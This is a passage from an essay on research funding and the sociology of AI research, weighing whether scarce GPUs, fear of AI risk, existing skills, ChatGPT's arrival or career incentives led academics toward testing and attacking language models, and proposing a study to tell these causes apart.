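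Companies are more closely involved in the research under the pilot's newer Deep Partnerships, in which a provider works with a few chosen projects. IBM, Red Hat and a shared academic cloud in Massachusetts began working with eight university projects in December 2025, according to Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects*. One project, at Boston University, involves interpreting and improving models that handle several kinds of data, according to the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*. Others deal with engineering problems, such as making agents reliable.

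In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the website where researchers apply, coordinate the providers and train users. NSF also plans regional hubs to widen access to machines and train people to use them.

The task force that designed the resource estimated that a full version would need $2.6 billion over six years, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ*. The award is a little over 1% of that, and it pays for running the service, so the chips have to come from elsewhere. In May 2024, officials hoped Congress would pass a bipartisan proposal to establish and fully fund the resource. Allen and Taufer describe a system still in transition in November 2026, with funding for NSF's older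 scheme for sharing supercomputers due to end in 2027.

### Computing time with a topic attached

Private donors can tie computing time to safety much more tightly than the government did. The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 research agenda. It runs a GPU cluster that academics can use for free if their project is on AI safety. OpenAI also limited its $10 million in API credits to security research.

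An offer like this makes it hard to separate the effects of scarcity and conviction. A group with four GPUs that is equally interested in medical images and in how language models withstand attacks would choose attacks, because the safety cluster would give it more GPUs only for that subject. The shortage would make the group responsive to the offer, but the donor's belief that AI is dangerous would determine the subject. A group with 300 GPUs of its own could ignore the offer. To measure how often this happens, we would need to know what the cluster's users worked on before they joined, since a donor who funds only safety research will also attract people who were already doing it.

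Governments elsewhere have mostly funded computing for broader purposes. The European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and serves science and industry. Britain's AI Research Resource is also open to many kinds of work, though its stated aims include reducing the risks of frontier models. Canada's national platform was meeting only about a fifth of the demand for GPUs by 2023.

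France and Switzerland each gave one project a very large share of a machine's computing time, to train BLOOM and Apertus respectively. Training the larger Apertus model took about twice as many operations as the American pilot had allocated to all its projects by mid-2024. The United States spread its computing time over hundreds of groups, which suits fine-tuning, evaluation and small models. The Swiss approach produced a large language model that academics can study from its training data onward, but left far less computing time for everyone else.

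## Was it scarcity, conviction or something else?

A group that takes free GPUs from a safety charity may be short of chips, afraid of AI, or both, and its papers would look the same in each case. At least three other causes could have led to those papers. Some researchers already had the right skills and kept using them. ChatGPT gave the whole field a new product to study. Grants, jobs and the pressure to publish quickly may also have favoured the work. The table shows what we should expect to see if each of these causes was the main one.

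| Main cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | Groups with few GPUs move towards testing and attacking models more than similar groups with many, and move back when they get more |
| Conviction about AI risk | Researchers who fear AI take up safety whatever their hardware, and the others mostly do not |
| Continuity of skills | Most of the new safety papers come from people who were already testing, attacking or dissecting smaller models |
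| A widely used product | Work on finished models jumps soon after ChatGPT, in companies as well as universities and on every topic |
| Incentives | Safety research grows fastest where grants are available, and among students who need papers and jobs |

The predictions overlap, so one that comes true is only weak evidence for its cause, but one that clearly fails is evidence that its cause was not the main one.

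### What scarcity leaves unexplained

Testing and attacking language models evidently also attracts people who could be training large ones, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If a shortage of chips were the main reason people chose this work, those with plenty of chips should have shown less interest in it. But companies have their own reasons for doing it, so we can't conclude that academics would have made the same choice with more GPUs.

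Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, found that academic and company papers on language processing grew more alike from 2000 to 2022, especially after big changes in technology. They used trained models to pick out the methods, tools and datasets named in each paper, then measured how much the two sectors' lists overlapped and how similar the texts were in meaning. If a shortage had pushed academics into a niche of their own, their papers should have become less like those of companies as the hardware gap widened.

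This is weaker evidence against the scarcity explanation than it looks. Papers that train BERT and papers that analyze it mention many of the same things, so the method may not separate people who build models from people who study them. The data also end in 2022, when the shift toward safety research was only beginning.

Companies may have influenced academics' topics more directly, through joint papers. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, sampled about 9,250 papers with published code in four areas of AI. Papers by university authors alone still dominated and differed clearly from papers with company authors. Mixed teams leaned towards companies' research questions, and their papers and code were more successful. Some academics may therefore study a company's model because a co-author works there. Scarcity could still explain this, since a company co-author may bring access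 to GPUs.

Other academics were just as short of chips but did something else. Hao and colleagues sorted papers on foundation models by subject area and put 86.4% under language processing and 5.7% under computer vision, which leaves about 8% for everything else, including security and explainability. Some jailbreak papers and many evaluations probably count as language processing, so safety research could make up more than 8%. But when they sorted the same papers by method, the largest group, 47.4%, proposed new algorithms, while 31.7% were empirical studies of existing models. University researchers led most of this work, and their most common contribution was still a new technique.

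Researchers had even more choice outside large models. Chen and colleagues found that papers on semantics (the meaning of words and sentences) and information extraction (pulling facts out of text), like those on subjects such as syntax, rarely used the largest GPU setups. Khandelwal and colleagues responded to the shortage by working out how to train models faster on the machines academics have. Togelius and Yannakakis stayed mostly with video games.

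### How many academics fear AI?

Conviction can explain the turn only if enough academics were worried early enough. The best evidence on timing is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of a series of statements. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of those who qualified, and 73% of them were academics.

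Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Some who disagreed said the comparison was too strong and that they would have accepted a milder version. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but Michael and colleagues left the definition to each respondent.

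The sample probably isn't representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. If the sample were representative, 36% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified would be nearly 2,300 people, and even a third of that number would be enough to fill many safety groups.

The date both supports and complicates the case for conviction. In the spring of 2022, these researchers already thought a catastrophe plausible, but few academics described their work as AI safety. Either something else turned that worry into a research topic, or people became more worried later.

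Michael and colleagues found that a larger share of respondents, 74%, thought private firms had too much influence over the field. The figure was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry. Someone who holds that view has a reason to test companies' products even if they don't fear that AI will end civilisation.

Later surveys give very different impressions depending on the question. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues e-mailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked each person for their single biggest worry about AI and sorted the written answers by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation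 and the effect on jobs.

The 36% and the 3.4% are compatible. A researcher can think a catastrophe plausible and still worry more about faked videos in the next election. Respondents to the 2022 survey did not have to choose between dangers, while those asked the later question could pick only one.

The most common worries about AI in 2024 can also lead to safety research. Someone who fears that criminals will use chatbots has a good reason to study jailbreaks. "Conviction" therefore covers at least two motives, fear of a catastrophe and concern about harm people are already doing with AI. People who contrast conviction with scarcity usually mean the first, but the second seems much more common.

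In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But academics leaned slightly towards agreeing that people generally overstate those risks, averaging 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. The few full-time safety researchers averaged 1.57.

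Many academics also did not know the ideas behind the fear. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, compared with 30% for the alignment problem. If such arguments had drawn large numbers of academics into safety research, more of them should recognise the terms, although researchers can run benchmarks without knowing the theory.

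All three surveys had low response rates of about 5%, 7.6% and 10%. Field also recruited through a safety fellowship, which supplied most of the safety researchers. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a different survey, the one behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". The 2024 survey had 2,778 respondents, and according to Field, roughly 40% of them gave a catastrophic outcome a chance above 10%.

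In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that survey's lead author defends its methods. The team ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the series is unusually useful here because it began well before the turn to safety. If fear rose across the field only after safety papers multiplied, conviction would look more like a result of that turn than a cause. But an average for the whole field cannot show whether the people who became worried were the ones who changed topic.

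### Old skills and a new product

Many of the skills needed to test and attack language models already existed. In the spring of 2022, Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents to name all the subfields they had worked in over the previous three years; 31% named interpretability and analysis, and 27% named resources and evaluation. Specialists in attacking image classifiers were also ready to move to language models. Such groups did not need to change their methods.

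Continuity with earlier research explains which groups moved first better than it explains how large the field became. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors in the main language-processing archive in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and the number of first-time authors had been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s. Someone who started a doctorate in 2023 had no earlier line of research to continue. Students can learn their professors' methods, though, so an old skill can spread through people who never chose it.

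The arrival of ChatGPT fits the timing best, because the surge in papers on foundation models came right after it. The gap in computing power had been widening for about a decade, and such gradual growth doesn't explain why so many people changed course within two years. Public attention did change suddenly. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that they felt pressure from outside interest on a scale the field had never known. One pointed out that the public had never gone to a website to try out a parser, a program that analyses grammar.

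But Meta released the first Llama models a few months after ChatGPT came out, so some of the jump after 2022 may be an effect of scarcity that could appear only once a good free model was available.

A popular product also explains a rise in every kind of research on language models, from medical uses to translation, but it doesn't explain why researchers would attack a model rather than apply it. That choice needs another explanation, such as the cycle that Gururaja's interviewees described, which ends with researchers turning to a method's flaws.

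### Jobs, grants and quick papers

Most new doctoral graduates in AI now go to industry. Citing Stanford's AI Index, Zhao and colleagues report that the share doing so rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share staying in academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%. A student who expects to work for a company has a reason to study the models that companies sell, and a paper exposing a weakness in one of them may attract its developers' attention.

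Companies also want people who can train models, perhaps even more. Scarcity and incentives work together here, because a student whose department owns a few dozen GPUs can't gain experience with a large training run but can build a good evaluation.

Grants are harder to trace, because only about 15% of the papers Hao and colleagues collected named a funding agency and country. Where the type of funder was clear, roughly 85% of papers had government money, 29% had company money and 10% had foundation money, and a paper could have more than one source. The small foundation share may suggest that private donors worried about AI did not draw large numbers of academics into the field. However, the totals cover every kind of paper on foundation models, and those donors' money may be concentrated in the small part that concerns safety. Government computing time came too late to have started the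 move toward testing and attacking language models.

Speed matters to students with a thesis to finish. In a separate survey of authors, Hao and colleagues found that the median project took 123 days and had four contributors. Testing or attacking a finished model fits that schedule, as does fine-tuning one for a new task. Interviewees described quick, obvious projects as insurance for young researchers in case riskier ones fail. They also thought that pressure on junior researchers to publish more papers reinforced whatever the field was already doing. One said that if you try to break with the prevailing approach, "you're gonna get bad reviews, and that's fatal these days".

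Pressure to publish quickly would therefore push students towards fashionable topics that are easy to finish. After 2022 those included jailbreaks, but also hundreds of ways to apply ChatGPT. This pressure helps explain why so many jailbreak papers resemble one another, but it does little to explain why a professor with a secure job would build a research programme around safety.

### What researchers say about their own reasons

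Among academics who have publicly explained their choices, Togelius and Yannakakis are the clearest example of scarcity influencing those choices, though neither turned to safety research.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known example of a researcher moved by conviction. Field names him among the scientists who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and since 2023 Bengio has said publicly that such fears led him to redirect his research towards safety. He founded Mila, one of the largest academic centres for machine learning, so he had more computing power than a small university lab, though Mila could not have trained a frontier model.

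The written answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected mention both the cost of computing and the dangers of AI, though respondents were describing their worries, not explaining why they chose a topic. One complained that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", and another feared "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Complaints about cost were much the rarer of the two, at 0.6% of answers.

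Reasons like these are weak evidence either way, partly because people choose them to suit an audience. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* kept existential risk in the background for its academic readers in 2021. A few years later, an applicant to a safety charity had good reason to emphasize the same worry. Anyone asking a government for more chips benefits from complaining about a shortage, and a professor known for her work on jailbreaks may not want to say that she began because she couldn't afford to do anything else.

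People can also be honestly mistaken about their reasons. Hardly anyone knows what they would have studied in a department with a thousand GPUs, and preferences adjust to circumstances. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, more than 72% of respondents thought the field was too focused on scale, and only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem. The scientific society AAAI (2025) reported a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. One of Gururaja's interviewees called scale "actually a bad way to achieve our goals".

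These may be sound scientific judgements, and an academic who holds them would not train a huge model even if someone paid for it. But academics may instead have come to these views by getting used to having little computing power. We cannot tell which from the surveys, because a researcher would give the same answer in both cases.

The work can also cause the worry, as when someone spends two years getting dangerous answers out of chatbots and becomes alarmed by how easy it is. Field found that the respondents who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, which could mean that learning about safety makes people worry or that worried people read about it. A survey taken after a researcher has changed topic can't show which came first.

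### How the causes can work together

Scarcity and conviction may have decided different things. The table shows four imaginary groups, all of them interested in language models.

| | Four GPUs | Several hundred GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | Jailbreaks a downloaded model | Trains models on tampered data to see what an attacker could do |
| Not worried about AI | Adapts a downloaded model to translate contracts | Pretrains its own translation model |

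In this picture, conviction determines whether a group works on safety at all, and scarcity determines what kind of safety research it does. A professor in the top left-hand corner could truthfully say that she studies jailbreaks both because she is worried about AI and because she can't afford anything else. Her worry explains why she works on safety instead of, for example, contract translation, and her budget explains why she studies jailbreaks instead of training models.

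The pattern fits what we know about the resources each kind of work requires. It would not hold if many groups in the bottom row worked on jailbreaks anyway because the papers were quick to write, and the many near-identical jailbreak papers suggest that some did.

Some groups may also have had two reasons to turn to safety, each sufficient alone. Suppose we knew that, of 100 groups that turned to safety, 30 did so only because they lacked chips, 30 only out of conviction, and 40 for both reasons. If everyone had plenty of GPUs, the first 30 would go back to building models, and if everyone were persuaded that AI is harmless, the second 30 would lose interest. Either change alone would leave 70 groups working on safety.

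If surveyed, 70 of these 100 groups could truthfully say that the shortage of computing power was reason enough for them to turn to testing and attacking language models. But more computing power would change the topic of only 30 groups, so it would be wrong to infer from the survey that it would change 70. The same holds for conviction. The question of which cause mattered more has no single answer here, but we can still ask how many groups would change topic if they had more GPUs.

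### A comparison that would settle it

No known study follows the same groups before and after they gained computing power. The closest work is correlational. Hao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared papers that used different hardware, and Besiroglu and colleagues compared subfields. The patterns they found are useful, but they can't show that having more GPUs led groups to change topics, because a group that likes large experiments will both acquire more GPUs and choose different topics.

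A comparison of winners and near misses in the National AI Research Resource would be much better. It could go like this:

1. Before the decision, each applicant reports how worried he or she is about AI and what the group would study with a thousand GPUs. Reviewers never see the answers.
2. The researchers running the study take the proposals that fell just above and just below the line where the computing time ran out. Reviewers liked all of these, so the two sets of groups should be similar.
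3. They follow both sets for two or three years and sort the papers by topic without knowing who won. They leave out papers from the proposed project, because each applicant had fixed that topic beforehand.
4. They compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not, even if some winners never used their time and some losers found GPUs elsewhere.

If scarcity pushed groups into safety research, the winners should gradually shift from testing and attacking models to building them. If conviction did, worried groups should stay with safety whether or not they won. If each cause explains part of the choice, as in the table of four groups, worried winners should stay with safety but move to kinds that need more computing power. Counting only safety papers would miss that change, so the sorting also has to record the type of work.

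The first round, with its 35 winners and perhaps 15 near misses, was too small for this. Suppose that 30% of the groups without extra computing time would end up working mainly on safety, and that the extra time would cut this to 15%. With so few groups, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by about 13 percentage points, nearly as much as the effect itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study would need

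(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 118

groups on each side. The programme has supported more than 800 projects, so this is within reach if the agencies have kept their rankings of the proposals they turned down. Rounds after the first would be better in any case, since the first favoured safety.

Even a good study of this kind would have limits. A large award still leaves a group with far less computing power than the frontier labs have. If the winners kept their old topics, that would show only that an award of this size does not change what they study. They might choose differently with ten thousand GPUs and a team of engineers. Groups that gave up on large experiments years ago may also never apply, so the study would leave out the people who have adapted most to scarcity.

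Recent GPU purchases offer another way to test whether scarcity mattered. Harvard, Texas and Princeton bought hundreds of GPUs in 2023 and 2024, and most other universities did not. Suppose the share of safety papers rose from 10% to 30% at universities without new machines and from 10% to 22% at those with them. The machines would then appear to have lowered the share by eight percentage points. But universities often buy machines because their professors ask for them, and the professors who push hardest may be the ones who want to train models, so their interests could explain some or all of the gap.

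Conviction is harder to test because researchers can't be assigned beliefs. But we can use beliefs they stated before they had a new topic to justify. Six months before ChatGPT was released, 327 researchers gave their subfields and their views on catastrophe in a survey by Michael and colleagues. If enough of them agreed to let someone match those answers to the papers they have written since, we could see whether those who thought a catastrophe plausible in 2022 were more likely to move into safety. Adding a record of each person's hardware would let the same comparison include scarcity.
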